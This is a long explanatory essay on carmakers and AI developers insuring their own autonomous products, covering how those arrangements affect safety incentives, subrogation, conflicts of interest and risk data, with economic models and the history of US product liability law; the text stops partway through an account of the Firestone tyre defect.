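# When Manufacturers Insure Their Own Autonomous Products: Safety Incentives, Conflicts of Interest and Risk Data

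## What it means for a manufacturer to insure its own autonomous product

Manufacturer-provided insurance is any arrangement in which the maker of a product, or a company it owns, promises to pay for losses the product causes. Most examples so far involve cars. In 2015 the consultancy KPMG imagined carmakers selling insurance as part of a vehicle's sticker price, with access to driving data determining who could price the risk. Carmakers moved into insurance well before any fully autonomous car was on sale. *Automakers' Insurance Offerings Will Have Broad Impact* (Wyatt, 2021) reports that Tesla began selling policies to its owners in California in 2019, General Motors announced a national plan in late 2020, and Ford indicated that it would follow.

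When a carmaker insures an ordinary car, its claims costs depend mostly on how well its customers drive. Once software does the steering and braking, more of those costs depend on the carmaker's own engineering, including the code it wrote.

### Insurance and liability in brief

A car owner pays an insurer a premium, and the insurer covers certain losses while the policy runs. The owner pays the first part of a loss, the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. Suppose 100 owners each pay $2,000 a year and one has a crash for which the insurer pays $100,000. The insurer has earned $200,000, so its loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums earned) is 50%. A second such crash raises the ratio to 100%, leaving nothing for staff, offices or commissions. Tabia's *Tesla insurance*, a paper for the consultancy Arthur D. Little, puts motor insurance claims at about 65%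 to 70% of earned premiums.

Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance, in which another company takes on part of their losses, either a fixed share of every claim or whatever exceeds an agreed amount. An insurer that has paid a claim can often recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, a right called subrogation. If a faulty brake caused a crash, for example, the insurer pays its customer first and then pursues the brake's maker. These definitions follow the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators.

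Legal responsibility for a crash depends on which of two bodies of law applies. A driver is liable for driving carelessly, and the driver's motor policy normally pays, up to its limit. Under product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for defects in its product's manufacture, design or warnings. This liability has no policy limit, so all the manufacturer's assets are at risk. Few crashes today lead to product liability claims. In *Insurance for Autonomous Vehicles*, the insurance lawyers Buchanan and Myers (2023) cite a figure from the US road-safety regulator that attributes 94% of crashes to driver error.

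Automation shifts crashes towards product liability, and how far depends largely on whether a human is supposed to be watching. Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), steers, brakes and navigates, but its manual makes the driver responsible for speed and control at all times, as quoted in the Changing Lanes newsletter's *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. Carmakers generally hold the driver responsible in this way. Robertson (2024) argues in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that this position is probably wrong in law, because makers advertise to win drivers' trust, that trust turns out to be misplaced, and drivers cannot always retake control in time. Robertson thinks the maker is more likely to bear the main share of the liability, and the driver perhaps a smaller one. In August 2025 a jury found against Tesla and awarded punitive damages over a crash involving its Autopilot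 system. Tesla had in the past relied on the argument that the driver knew what he was doing, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

A driverless car has no driver to blame for a crash. An official of the engineers' association SAE told Fortune (2020) that the industry's joint work on safety standards assumed the manufacturer was ultimately responsible for how the system behaves. But a driverless crash does not necessarily involve a defect. Buchanan and Myers give the example of a car that damages someone's property when it swerves to avoid a pedestrian, where it is far from obvious that the software was defective.

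### The forms it takes

An affiliated insurer is a licensed insurance company, owned by the manufacturer, that sells policies to the product's owners. Tesla Insurance is the best-known case. A pure captive also belongs to the manufacturer, but it insures only the company that owns it. NAIC's *Captive Insurance Companies* describes captives as "essentially a form of self-insurance", and about 90% of Fortune 500 companies have one. A firm can also self-insure without an insurance company by paying losses from its own funds, as a company that runs its own fleet of robotaxis might.

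Fronting makes it harder for outsiders to tell who carries the risk. A licensed outside insurer issues the policy, but another company carries some or all of the risk, so the insurer named on the policy may pay nothing in the end. Captives often depend on fronting because they lack a licence to issue policies themselves. According to Captive.com's *How Do Captive Insurers Use Reinsurance?*, the licensed insurer writes the policy for the captive's parent and passes the risk to the captive through a reinsurance contract.

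A carmaker can also appear to insure its cars when it does not. Tabia points out that a carmaker can enter insurance as an agent that sells another company's policies, an administrator that handles claims for other insurers, or an insurer. The customer may see the same logo in the same app in all three cases, but the carmaker has money at stake in a crash only when it is the insurer. In 2025 the California Department of Insurance (2025) brought enforcement actions over Tesla owners' policies against Tesla Insurance Services, Tesla Insurance Company and an outside insurer, State National. Owners would have had difficulty telling from those names which company's money backed their policy.

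Two looser forms, public promises and indemnities, involve no insurance company. A maker may publicly promise to accept responsibility when its system is driving. Wyatt noted in 2021 that several carmakers had done so for their future fully autonomous cars. Such a promise carries no premium, and a victim may struggle to enforce it unless a contract or statute backs it. An indemnity is firmer because the maker promises in the sales contract to cover the buyer's losses or legal costs. AI developers give business customers such indemnities.

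### One crash, five ways of paying for it

Suppose a car's driving software misclassifies a closed lane as open and steers the car into a stationary van. Repairs and medical bills come to $100,000. The example assumes that the software error is the sole legal cause and that any policy covers the whole loss. It leaves out premiums and lawyers' fees.

| Arrangement | Who pays first | Final cost to the maker's group | Final cost to outsiders | Who would gain by suing the maker for recovery |
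|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside insurer, no recovery | Outside insurer | $0 | $100,000 | The insurer, if a suit costs less than it brings in |
| Outside insurer, full recovery | Outside insurer | $100,000 | $0 | The insurer, which has done so |
| Affiliated insurer | Affiliated insurer | $100,000 | $0 | Nobody |
| Affiliated insurer with half its losses reinsured outside the group | Affiliated insurer | $50,000 | $50,000 | The reinsurer, for its half |
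| Maker's self-insured fleet | Maker | $100,000 | $0 | Nobody |

An outside insurer might not try to recover $100,000 from the maker even when the software was to blame, because it would have to prove the fault. Buchanan and Myers expect such cases to require sophisticated investigation of individual components and their algorithms, and they note that an autonomous vehicle can generate more than 100 terabytes of data in an eight-hour shift. A claim of this size may not justify hiring the experts. The insurer then absorbs the loss and, if such crashes recur, charges owners of that model more. This affects the maker only by making its car more expensive to own, but that can still matter. Tesla's finance chief, Zach Kirkhorn, told investors that the company went into insurance because outside insurers' premiums were high, as Carrier Management (2023) reported.

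When a motor insurer recovers a payout from the manufacturer, a process called subrogation, the cost falls on the company whose product was at fault. The insurer Travelers, in a white paper that Buchanan and Myers summarise, counts this as a key benefit of ordinary motor insurance, because the prospect of subrogation gives makers a reason to build safer vehicles. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act of 2018, the motor insurer compensates the victim and may then recover from the manufacturer. Recovery will often be partial. If a court put 30% of the blame on a driver who should have been supervising, the insurer would get back $70,000 of a $100,000 payout. The maker may also hold product liability insurance, in which case another outside company pays and has an interest in why the software failed.

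When the affiliated insurer pays, it has no reason to sue its parent to recover the money. If it sued and won, the manufacturer would send $100,000 to a company it already owns, and the group would be poorer by the legal fees. Nobody else has a loss to recover, because the owners of the car and the van have had their repairs paid for, and if the van's insurer paid first, the affiliated insurer has reimbursed it. Buchanan and Myers treat this as an efficiency, writing that insurance from the manufacturer "eliminates the need for subrogation litigation", though they add that this holds in theory and ignores reinsurance and much else.

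In *Richards v. Allstate Insurance* (1995), a West Virginia court restated the related principle that an insurer cannot use subrogation against its own policyholder, partly because that would put the insurer in a conflict of interest. The principle does not quite cover a carmaker whose subsidiary insures the car's owner, because the carmaker is not the policyholder. But it would be pointless for the subsidiary to sue its own parent, so there is no suit in which an outsider might have examined the software and a judge might have ruled on it. Injured people can still sue the maker directly, as the 2025 Autopilot case shows, but those whose losses the insurer has promptly and fully paid have little reason to.

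The maker may still care who gets the blame when a crash costs more than the policy limit. If a crash costs $400,000 and the limit is $100,000, a driver at fault owes $300,000 after the affiliated insurer pays its $100,000. If the software was at fault, the maker owes all $400,000. The insurer that is supposed to defend the driver therefore belongs to a group that saves $300,000 when the driver loses. Drivers and their insurers normally want the same result, but Wyatt warns that they may become adversaries once the carmaker is both the insurer and the main defendant. The problem may not arise when two makes of car collide, since each company then has reason to blame the other and side with its own customer. When both cars are the same make and the maker insures both, the two drivers might end up opposing the manufacturer.

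Reinsurance again gives an outside company a financial interest in the maker's crashes. A one-brand insurer especially needs it. Tabia observes that such an insurer's portfolio is concentrated on a single make and that make's driving systems, so it may have to hold more capital than a general insurer. If a reinsurer covers half of every loss, it pays $50,000 after the $100,000 crash and would like the maker to repay it. But the claim against the maker starts with the insurer that paid the customer, which is the maker's own subsidiary, and whether the reinsurer can force it to sue depends on their contract. The reinsurer has more reliable leverage at the next renewal, when it can raise its price, ask for driving data or decline to renew. Reinsurance also weakens the maker's incentive to prevent crashes because someone else pays part of the loss, an effect insurers call moral hazard. A software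 fix that would prevent one such crash a year now saves the group $50,000 instead of $100,000.

In a self-insured fleet, the maker owns the car and its software drives it. The van's owner claims against the company directly, and the company pays. Paying through a pure captive changes the company's accounts, and possibly its tax bill, but the company still bears the loss. Buchanan and Myers expect some fleet operators to pay for typical accidents themselves and buy policies with high deductibles against a catastrophe across the whole network. The maker would then bear the full cost of the $100,000 crash, but only part of the cost if one faulty update caused hundreds of crashes in a day. Outsiders may not be able to tell which plan a company has chosen. Changing Lanes reports that Tesla has not publicly disclosed how it structures the insurance for its robotaxi service in Austin.

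### Two rival claims

The case for manufacturers insuring their own products is that a manufacturer that pays the claims will fix the faults. On a January 2023 earnings call reported by Carrier Management, Elon Musk said that insuring its own cars gives Tesla "a good feedback loop". He said Tesla knew little about what repairs cost while other insurers covered them. Once it handled claims itself, it changed the car's design and software to make repairs cheaper, and he said small changes to the bumper had an enormous effect. His examples concern the cost of repairs after a crash and don't show whether the loop also prevents crashes. As part of a thought experiment, Tabia expects that it could, because accident data from the whole fleet could improve the driver-assistance systems.

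One objection is that a manufacturer insuring its own product judges itself, so faults stay hidden. An outside insurer that has just lost $100,000 on a claim has a reason to find out whether the software failed and, if it did, to argue this in court or raise next year's premium. The manufacturer's subsidiary has less reason to do either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) makes this argument about AI developers and their pure captives. Captives share their parents' interests and let them disclose less than an outside insurer would require, and Trout concludes that they would do little or nothing to correct a developer's incentives. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain business from the ban on captives that the article recommends, although the company did not fund the research. The argument also applies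 less well to an affiliated insurer, which, unlike a pure captive, has outside customers who can complain or leave.

Both arguments could be true of the same company. It might redesign a bumper because it pays for the repairs, but not disclose a steering fault because only its own employees have read the claim files.

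## What economic theory predicts when maker and insurer are the same

Economists treat safety as spending that a company weighs against the harm it expects to pay for. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) sets out the standard model, in which a company spends x on precautions and an accident that does harm h occurs with probability p(x). Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. The company reaches that point by adding precautions until another dollar spent would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm.

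A manufacturer seldom pays for all the harm its product does. Some victims never find out that the product caused the harm, and others decide that a lawsuit would cost too much. Shavell calls this escape from liability. A manufacturer that pays for only a share s of the harm minimises x + s·p(x)h, where x is its spending on safety, p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm an accident causes. It therefore spends too little on safety. With a share of 30%, it spends another dollar only if that dollar prevents at least $3.33 of expected harm.

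Suppose a carmaker could fix a weakness in its driving system for $100 per car per year. The fix would cut a car's yearly probability of crashing from 2.0% to 1.6%, and a crash does $50,000 of harm on average, so the fix would prevent $200 of expected harm per car each year (0.4% of $50,000). A maker that bears 30% of the harm would save only $60 and wouldn't make the fix, while one that bears 90% would save $180 and would make it. The fix saves the maker money only if it bears more than 50% of the harm. If a maker that bears less than that has a million cars on the road, it avoids spending $100 million a year on the fix, but its cars have 4,000 more crashes, which do $200 million of harm.

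Selling insurance can move a maker across that line. The 30% might describe a maker whose customers all use outside insurers, if those insurers recover their money from it in three crashes out of ten. If a subsidiary of the maker insures every car instead, its share might be 90%, with the other 10% made up of deductibles and losses above the policy limit.

The subsidiary also pays for crashes that the maker would never have had to pay for under product liability. If a drowsy driver runs into a wall, the car probably has no defect, and a maker that only sells cars loses nothing. A maker that also insures the car pays for the crash, so it gains from adding a better drowsiness warning. It also has reason to care how people use the system. Shavell distinguishes how carefully someone does a risky activity from how much of it they do, such as how many miles they drive, and points out that full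 insurance can make them pay for both. For example, a carmaker that pays for crashes might stop its system from operating in heavy rain, even if its engineers can't make the software any better.

### What weakens the pressure

Some owners will buy their insurance elsewhere. If one owner in ten takes the maker's policy, and the maker bears 90% of the harm on those cars and 30% on the others, its average share is 36%. The fix then saves the maker $72 per car, so it still declines to make the fix unless it can fix only the cars it insures. A third of owners would have to buy the policy before fixing every car paid for itself. That threshold is lower for a large fleet if the fix is mostly software, because the maker writes the code once. With twice as many cars, the same engineering bill might come to $50 per car, and even a maker with a 30% share would save money by making the fix.

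Reinsurance can also change the decision. A maker that bears 90% of the harm and passes half of it to a reinsurer saves only $90 per car by making the fix. It would go ahead only if the reinsurer noticed the fix and cut its price by more than $10 per car.

The maker can also recoup its losses from its customers. Suppose its subsidiary can add half of this year's claims to next year's premiums. A fix that prevents $180 of claims then also reduces future premiums by $90, so it is worth only $90 to the maker, which again declines to make it. In this example, the fix stops paying for itself once the maker can recoup about 44% of its losses.

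Shavell notes that even fully insured people have a reason to be careful if claims raise their later premiums. This works because the careless person pays the higher premium. But when a carmaker insures its customers, the customer pays the higher premium for a fault that only the maker can fix.

Customers can leave, which limits how much the maker can recoup. If the subsidiary has become expensive, an outside insurer will undercut it. If the car crashes too often, outside insurers will see the same crashes and raise their prices too, and the owner can pay less only by switching to another make. The pressure on the maker then comes from lost car sales. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* describes how makers in competitive markets add the cost of greater safety to the price, so that buyers in effect purchase a liability policy with the product. A buyer who understood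 this would rather pay $100 more for a fixed car than $200 more to insure an unfixed one. Few buyers could make that comparison, because they would have to know what next year's premium would be and why.

### When the harm exceeds what the maker can pay

The analysis so far assumes that the maker can pay whatever it owes. Now suppose a firm's product has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of harm, perhaps through one faulty update that reaches every vehicle at once. The firm has $400 million in assets and could remove the risk entirely for $10 million a year. The expected harm is $20 million a year, so the fix is worth twice its cost. But the firm can lose only the $400 million it has, which makes its own expected loss $4 million a year, so it declines to spend $10 million on the fix. Economists call a firm judgment-proof when it could not pay for all the harm it might cause, and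 the harm it could not pay for does not deter it.

A captive funded by the same parent does not by itself change how much the group can lose. If the firm moves $100 million of its $400 million into a captive, a disaster still costs the group $400 million at most. Even if the captive charged a realistic premium of $20 million a year, the money would stay in the group, and the parent could take it back as a dividend in the 99 years out of 100 without a disaster. The captive would make a difference only if a regulator forced it to keep money that the parent would otherwise have paid to its shareholders, because the group would then have more to lose.

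An outside insurer that promised to pay the whole $2 billion would need to charge at least $20 million a year while the risk remained, and next to nothing once the firm had removed it. The firm would then spend $10 million on the fix to save $20 million in premiums. The policy needn't cover the whole loss. With $600 million of outside cover, the fix would save $6 million in premiums and $4 million of the firm's own expected loss, which equals its cost. With any more cover, the fix would save the firm more than it costs.

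The firm won't buy this cover voluntarily, because it would pay $20 million a year to insure against a liability that costs it only $4 million. In Shavell's version, someone with $20,000 faces a 10% chance of owing $100,000. Full cover would cost $10,000, and 80% of that premium would go towards harm that this person could not have paid for. This is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

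Compulsory insurance helps only if the insurer can see what precautions its customer takes. Otherwise the insurer must charge careful and careless firms the same premium, and a fully insured firm gains nothing from making the fix. In Shavell's simplest model, such a firm takes no care, which is a worse outcome than if it were uninsured and had its own $400 million at risk.

An insurer that can't observe how careful a customer is can leave part of the loss uninsured. In another of Shavell's examples, a $1,000 precaution lowers the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. With full cover, the customer has no reason to take the precaution, and the premium is $10,000. With $60,000 of cover, the customer still has $40,000 at stake. The precaution then reduces the customer's expected uninsured loss by $1,200, which is more than it costs, so the customer takes it and pays a premium of $4,200.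 *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (Ge and Zhu, 2023) models the same problem for the developer of a medical-diagnosis system. The insurer sees the system's losses but not the developer's effort, and it sets the premium and level of cover knowing that the developer will then choose the level of effort that suits it best.

A maker that insures its own cars avoids this problem because it knows what precautions it took and pays for the resulting losses itself. This is the best theoretical argument for the arrangement, but it holds only for losses the group can afford.

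Large companies can afford to pay for most accidents. Trout finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof in the traditional sense, and notes that for a firm with considerable assets the problem matters only in large catastrophes. Trout also discusses a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a bankrupt firm's owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. If the owners of the $400 million firm expected future profits worth more than $600 million today, the fix would pay for itself even without insurance. The model also predicts that a firm will take less care than usual if it is more likely to fail because of poor sales than because of an accident. For example, a start-up that expects to run out of money within two years has little reason to spend it on preventing a disaster that might happen once in a hundred years.

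### What a promise to pay tells the buyer

A promise to pay for crashes can also show buyers which car is safer. Suppose one maker's cars have a 1.6% yearly chance of a $50,000 crash and a rival's have a 2.0% chance, but buyers can't tell them apart. Covering all the harm costs the safer maker $800 per car and the rival $1,000. If the safer maker sells the cover for $900, the rival would lose $100 on every car by matching it, so the offer gives buyers some evidence that a car is safer. Grossman (1981) extended this reasoning in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Buyers who know that the best makers can afford a full warranty will suspect any maker that offers less, so even middling makers have a reason to offer one.

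The promise is a stronger signal the more money a bad maker would lose by making it. A rival that wants to grow quickly might accept the $100 loss, or offer a policy that looks the same but has narrower terms. Scheffman and Appelbaum, in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, model buyers who know little about a product's reliability and whose impressions depend partly on the warranty and the advertising. A carmaker with such buyers could improve its cars' reputation through warranties and advertising alone.

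In 1981 the legal scholar George Priest proposed a different explanation of warranties, the investment theory, in which a warranty assigns each loss to whichever party can prevent it, or insure against it, more cheaply. Replacing worn tyres costs an owner less than monitoring them would cost the maker, but only the maker can correct software that misreads a lane. An early reply objected that Priest had neglected many competing explanations for what warranties contain. But if the theory is roughly right, makers should take on more crash losses as software takes over more of the driving. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) similarly predict that demand for motor insurance will fall as liability moves to manufacturers, who can bear the risk themselves more easily than individual drivers can.

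Priest's theory also implies that the maker shouldn't cover every loss while the owner can still help prevent crashes. An owner whose policy pays for every crash has less reason to replace worn tyres, or to watch the road while supervising the software. A deductible leaves the owner with some of the loss but reduces the maker's share by the same amount. When both can prevent the same crash, no way of splitting the loss gives each of them the full incentive to prevent it.

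### Where selling cars and insuring them conflict

The simple model assumes that the subsidiary prices risk accurately and pays what it owes. A company that also sells the cars has reasons to misprice risk and to pay less than it owes.

A maker that insures its own cars might cut premiums to sell more of them. Suppose it charges 100 owners $300 less than their cover costs, losing $30,000 a year. If it earns $5,000 on each car, seven extra sales make up the first year's loss, even after the same discount for the seven new owners. Buyers may take the low premium as evidence that the car is safe. The discount doesn't weaken the maker's reason to prevent crashes, because the maker still pays every claim and, having advertised cheap insurance, will find it harder to recoup its losses by raising the price. Outside insurers also underprice at times. Trout notes that insurers entering a new market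 may do so to win customers and to gather claims data before their competitors, so a low premium is weak evidence of safety whether the maker or an outside insurer charges it.

An insurance subsidiary has no reason to sue its parent, so fewer disputes about the software reach a court. This hurts outside insurers covering the same model most. Suppose there are a million of these cars, the maker insures 200,000 of them, and each car causes $1,000 of expected harm a year. Outside insurers cover $800 million of that harm. A court ruling that the software was defective would help them recover a larger share from the maker, and each extra ten percentage points would cost the maker $80 million. The maker therefore has good reason to settle its own customers' claims promptly and without argument, which benefits those customers but deprives outside insurers of a ruling they could have used.

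Any insurer can profit by underpaying claims, which harms customers directly. When the insurer belongs to the maker, underpayment also weakens the maker's incentive to improve safety. A maker that should bear 90% of the harm but pays only half of what it owes bears 45%, and it no longer makes the $100 fix. In a version of their work condensed for the Cato Institute, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue acknowledge that liability insurers can face a conflict of interest because they both pay the claims and run the customer's legal defence, though they think the arrangement settles the vast majority of disputes at reasonably low cost. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a carmaker also has a motive to pay generously because it hopes to sell the claimant another car, but theory alone doesn't establish which motive is stronger.

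Insurers can also reduce what they owe without making anyone safer. Trout distinguishes harm from liability, giving the example of a firm that destroys records of its own negligence. According to research Trout cites, cyber insurers helped their customers by hiring lawyers who hid damaging information. Those were outside insurers, so independence does not guarantee openness. On a small claim, a carmaker's subsidiary may even have less reason than an outside insurer to dispute fault. Blaming the customer saves the group nothing if the subsidiary pays whether the customer or the software caused the crash.

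The lack of an outside judgement of risk is harder to dismiss, because a maker that pays for its crashes responds to what it believes they will cost. Suppose the maker with the 90% share thinks its cars have a 1.0% chance of crashing each year, when the true figure is 2.0%. It expects the fix to lower the chance to 0.8% and save it $90, so it rejects the fix. With routine crashes, the maker would soon discover its mistake, because a million cars would have 20,000 crashes in the first year instead of the 10,000 it expected. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a firm could go decades believing the chance was zero without seeing a claim that contradicted it. An outside insurer might have refused to cover the disaster at a price that assumed it would never happen.

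Researchers disagree about whether outsiders can judge such risks. A chapter published by the National Academies argues that useful risk assessment is impossible in the car, aviation, drug and chemical industries because there are too many variables to isolate. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers can do better with risks they have identified. For instance, they appear to have priced nuclear accidents reasonably well. But the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic caught them unprepared. An outside insurer that had never imagined a particular software failure would be no better at pricing it than the maker.

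### Whether insurers can act as regulators

The case for outside insurance depends on insurers doing more than collecting premiums. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that insurers can do much of a safety regulator's work, and sometimes do it better than government. Once an insurer has collected a premium, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss, and it can attract customers by finding cheap precautions and sharing the savings with them. It can also charge careful customers less, refuse the riskiest ones and advise the others.

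Product liability insurers are among their examples. According to the condensed version from the Cato Institute, these insurers ask a manufacturer how it designs, builds and inspects each product, whether its parts contain anything dangerous and how many units it sells. Some also review designs and warning labels. Health and life insurers do much worse at controlling product risks because they seldom know which products their customers use. Motor insurers seem to fall between the two. They know which car each customer drives and pay for an institute that crash-tests cars, but they don't routinely see how a carmaker tested its software. A maker that covers its own product liability gives up the kind of insurer most likely to ask how it designs, builds and inspects its products.

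Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), reply that most of this only offsets the carelessness that insurance itself causes. Suppose a group of firms would cause 100 accidents a year without insurance, but become less careful once insured and cause 120. If their insurers' inspections bring the number down to 110, the inspections have helped, but the public would still have been safer without insurance. The insurers would deserve to be called regulators only if they brought the number below 100. Abraham and Schwarcz also doubt that insurers will invest much in prevention where competition is strong. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor, which can charge less because it did not have to pay for the work.

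Avraham and Porat (2023) are even more suspicious of insurers, arguing in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that they can gain from a more dangerous world because danger increases demand for insurance. In their example, ransomware, insurers' payments fund further attacks, which increase demand for policies. Trout reports that other scholars dispute this. A carmaker seems unlikely to want more danger, since a reputation for crashes would cost it more in car sales than it could earn from premiums.

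Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, tries to work out when each side is right. The measure is the net regulatory effect, which is the harm insurance prevents minus the harm moral hazard adds. In the example above, 90 accidents would be a net effect of ten fewer, while 110 would be a net hazard. Trout first looks for reasons firms would take too little care without insurance, such as being judgment-proof, expecting a government bailout or being overconfident. If there are none, insurance has nothing to correct. Trout then considers whether the insurer is likely to correct the problem, which depends on the customer, the risk, the insurer and its competition. For example, an insurer gives more attention to a large customer with a large policy than to thousands of small ones.

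On this analysis, insurers have less room to improve safety in what Trout calls product accidents, where the victims are the firm's own customers. Customers who understand the danger will pay more for a safer product. If car buyers knew that the $100 fix would spare them $200 of expected harm, they would pay up to $200 extra for it, and the maker would fit it even without liability. Insurance therefore adds little to the incentive, and the moral hazard it creates is less harmful. Trout allows for several exceptions. Buyers may be unable to judge how safe a product is, in which case an outside insurer's assessment can help them. Safety research may also have high upfront costs and benefit competitors, so no single maker wants to pay for it.

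Cars fit this category only in part, because they also injure pedestrians and people in other vehicles. If 60% of the harm from a crash falls on strangers, an informed but selfish buyer would pay only $80 for the $100 fix, and the maker wouldn't fit it unless it had to pay for the strangers' injuries. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same point about advanced AI, where much of the risk falls on people who neither build nor use the system. Insurance therefore has more to correct when a driverless car injures a cyclist than when it injures its own passengers.

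Trout's objection to pure captives, that they share their parents' interests, follows from the first step of the framework. A captive has no reason to resist when its parent is overconfident, rushes a product to market ahead of competitors or neglects research that would help the whole industry. It also faces less discipline than other insurers. An ordinary insurer that takes on too much risk may lose its good credit rating and then its customers, but a captive has no outside customers to lose. Trout expects that a captive would take on the extra risk if its parent asked, and accept the downgrade with little concern.

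This doesn't make captives harmful in themselves. A captive creates no moral hazard because the maker still bears its own losses, though it also has no regulatory effect because nobody else inspects the maker. For ordinary crashes, bearing those losses may well be enough incentive. A solvent robotaxi company that pays for every collision already has reason to make the $100 fix, and an outside policy could weaken that incentive if the insurer didn't notice whether the company had made it. But the incentive is too weak for the firm with $400 million in assets and a $2 billion risk.

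Trout would prefer to insure such risks through a mutual, a company that its policyholders own together. A pure captive resembles a mutual with a single member, and some of Trout's arguments for mutuals apply to both. The insurer's interests match those of its owners, who have little reason to hide information from it. But each member of a mutual pays for the others' accidents, so a developer that wanted to skip the $10 million fix would have to persuade competitors who would share the cost of the disaster. Trout would therefore require the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, encourage them to form a mutual and bar them from using pure captives.

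## The historical record: product liability, self-insured manufacturers and independent insurers

In the early twentieth century, American manufacturers paid for little of the harm their products did. An injured person could generally sue only whoever had sold them the product, and carmakers sold to dealers. Courts in New York, New Jersey and California changed this over the next fifty years.

### How the law moved losses onto manufacturers

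In *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), Donald MacPherson had been thrown from his Buick when a wooden wheel collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, and it argued that it owed MacPherson nothing because he had bought the car from a dealer. New York's highest court held that if a product would be dangerous when carelessly made, its maker owes a duty of care to the people it expects to use it. Buick could have found the weak wood by inspecting the wheel. After the ruling, an injured person still had to prove that the maker had been careless, which was often impossible from outside the factory.

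In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's supreme court refused to let carmakers use a limited warranty to avoid liability for other losses. Helen Henningsen was driving a ten-day-old Plymouth when the steering failed and the car hit a wall. The crash did so much damage that nobody could tell which part had been faulty. The sales contract, on a form that the major carmakers shared, promised to replace defective parts and disclaimed all other liability. The court would not enforce the disclaimer, partly because a buyer who disliked it would have met the same terms at the other big carmakers. It held that the car came with an implied promise that it was fit to drive.

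*Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) removed the need for a contract between the manufacturer and the injured person. William Greenman was using a home power tool to shape a piece of wood when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had given notice of his warranty claim too late. California's supreme court held that a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product whether or not it was careless, and whatever the warranty says. Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote the opinion, had explained the reasoning in a 1944 case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle. An injury might ruin its victim, but the manufacturer could insure against it and spread the cost among its customers. Most states had followed California by the late 1970s. In a sense, this made every manufacturer an insurer of its own products, though only against defects.

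### The insurance crises and the move to self-insurance

Traynor's reasoning assumed that manufacturers could buy insurance. In the mid-1970s product liability premiums jumped, and some small manufacturers said they could no longer afford coverage. In 1977 a federal task force partly blamed insurers, which had kept few separate records of product claims and so had little basis for their prices. It also blamed unsafe manufacturing and uncertainty in the law.

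Congress responded with the Product Liability Risk Retention Act of 1981. The act let manufacturers and sellers form risk retention groups, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. An ordinary insurer generally needs a licence in every state where it sells policies, but a risk retention group licensed in one state could cover members in every state. The act also let businesses form purchasing groups to buy cover jointly from an ordinary insurer. Few companies formed risk retention groups at first, because premiums had fallen again by the time the act passed.

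In the second, worse crisis, premiums for general liability insurance roughly tripled between 1984 and 1986, and insurers cut their limits, excluded pollution and turned some customers away. The Liability Risk Retention Act of 1986 extended the scheme from product liability to most other business liability. Members of a risk retention group must face similar risks, and only the insured may own the group. The act excludes personal policies, so a carmaker can't use one to insure its customers' private cars. Several robotaxi companies could in principle use a group to cover their own liability.

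Large companies also founded insurers outside this scheme. Thirty-four of them set up ACE in 1985 to cover very large liability losses, and another consortium set up XL the following year. Both insurers were first owned by their customers but later sold shares to the public. ACE is now Chubb, one of the world's largest commercial insurers. Many other companies created captives or paid their own claims.

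In a 1987 Yale Law Journal article, George Priest, who proposed the investment theory of warranties, blamed the courts for the insurance crisis of the 1980s. He argued that wider liability had pushed the safest companies out of the insurance market. Suppose four manufacturers expect yearly claims of $1 million, $3 million, $4 million and $9 million, and each will pay up to 1.5 times its expected claims for insurance. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges the average, $4.25 million. The safest company would pay at most $1.5 million, so it leaves. The average for the other three is $5.3 million, above the second company's limit of $4.5 million, so it leaves too. The price then rises to $6.5 million and drives out the third, whose limit is $6 million. On this view, expanding liability defeated Traynor's purpose by making insurance scarcer. Priest also thought liability was an expensive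 way to insure consumers, and a regressive one because everyone pays for it in the price of the product but people with high incomes collect more for lost earnings.

In 1988 the economist Ralph Winter offered another explanation. Insurers can sell only as much cover as their capital will support, and raising new capital is slow and costly. After a run of unexpected losses, they therefore ration cover and charge more for it until profits rebuild their capital. Winter's account better explains why the crisis ended. Premiums began to fall in the late 1980s, when many states had limited damages but none had returned to the law before *Greenman*. Priest's account better explains why so many large companies kept their captives after outside cover became cheap again. Both could easily be right, since a shortage of capital might have driven companies away from outside insurers and the safest ones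 might then have had no reason to return.

On either account, companies insured themselves because outside cover was expensive or unavailable, and Tesla later gave the same reason. That motive doesn't show what happened to safety once manufacturers handled more of their own claims, but two well-documented defects give some idea of what can go wrong.

### Firestone tyres

Ford fitted many of its Explorer sport utility vehicles with Firestone's ATX and Wilderness tyres. At speed, the tread and one steel belt could separate from the belt beneath, which could cause the driver to lose control and the vehicle to roll over.

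Samuel Boyden, an analyst at State Farm, which insured about one in five American cars, noticed the failures in reports from the company's claims offices. In sworn testimony to the House Commerce Committee (2001), Boyden said he e-mailed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that investigates vehicle defects, on 22 July 1998. He reported 21 cases involving Firestone ATX tyres, 14 of them on Ford Explorers. He received no particular response, and mentioned the tyres again in two telephone calls in 1999. NHTSA had no record of the calls.

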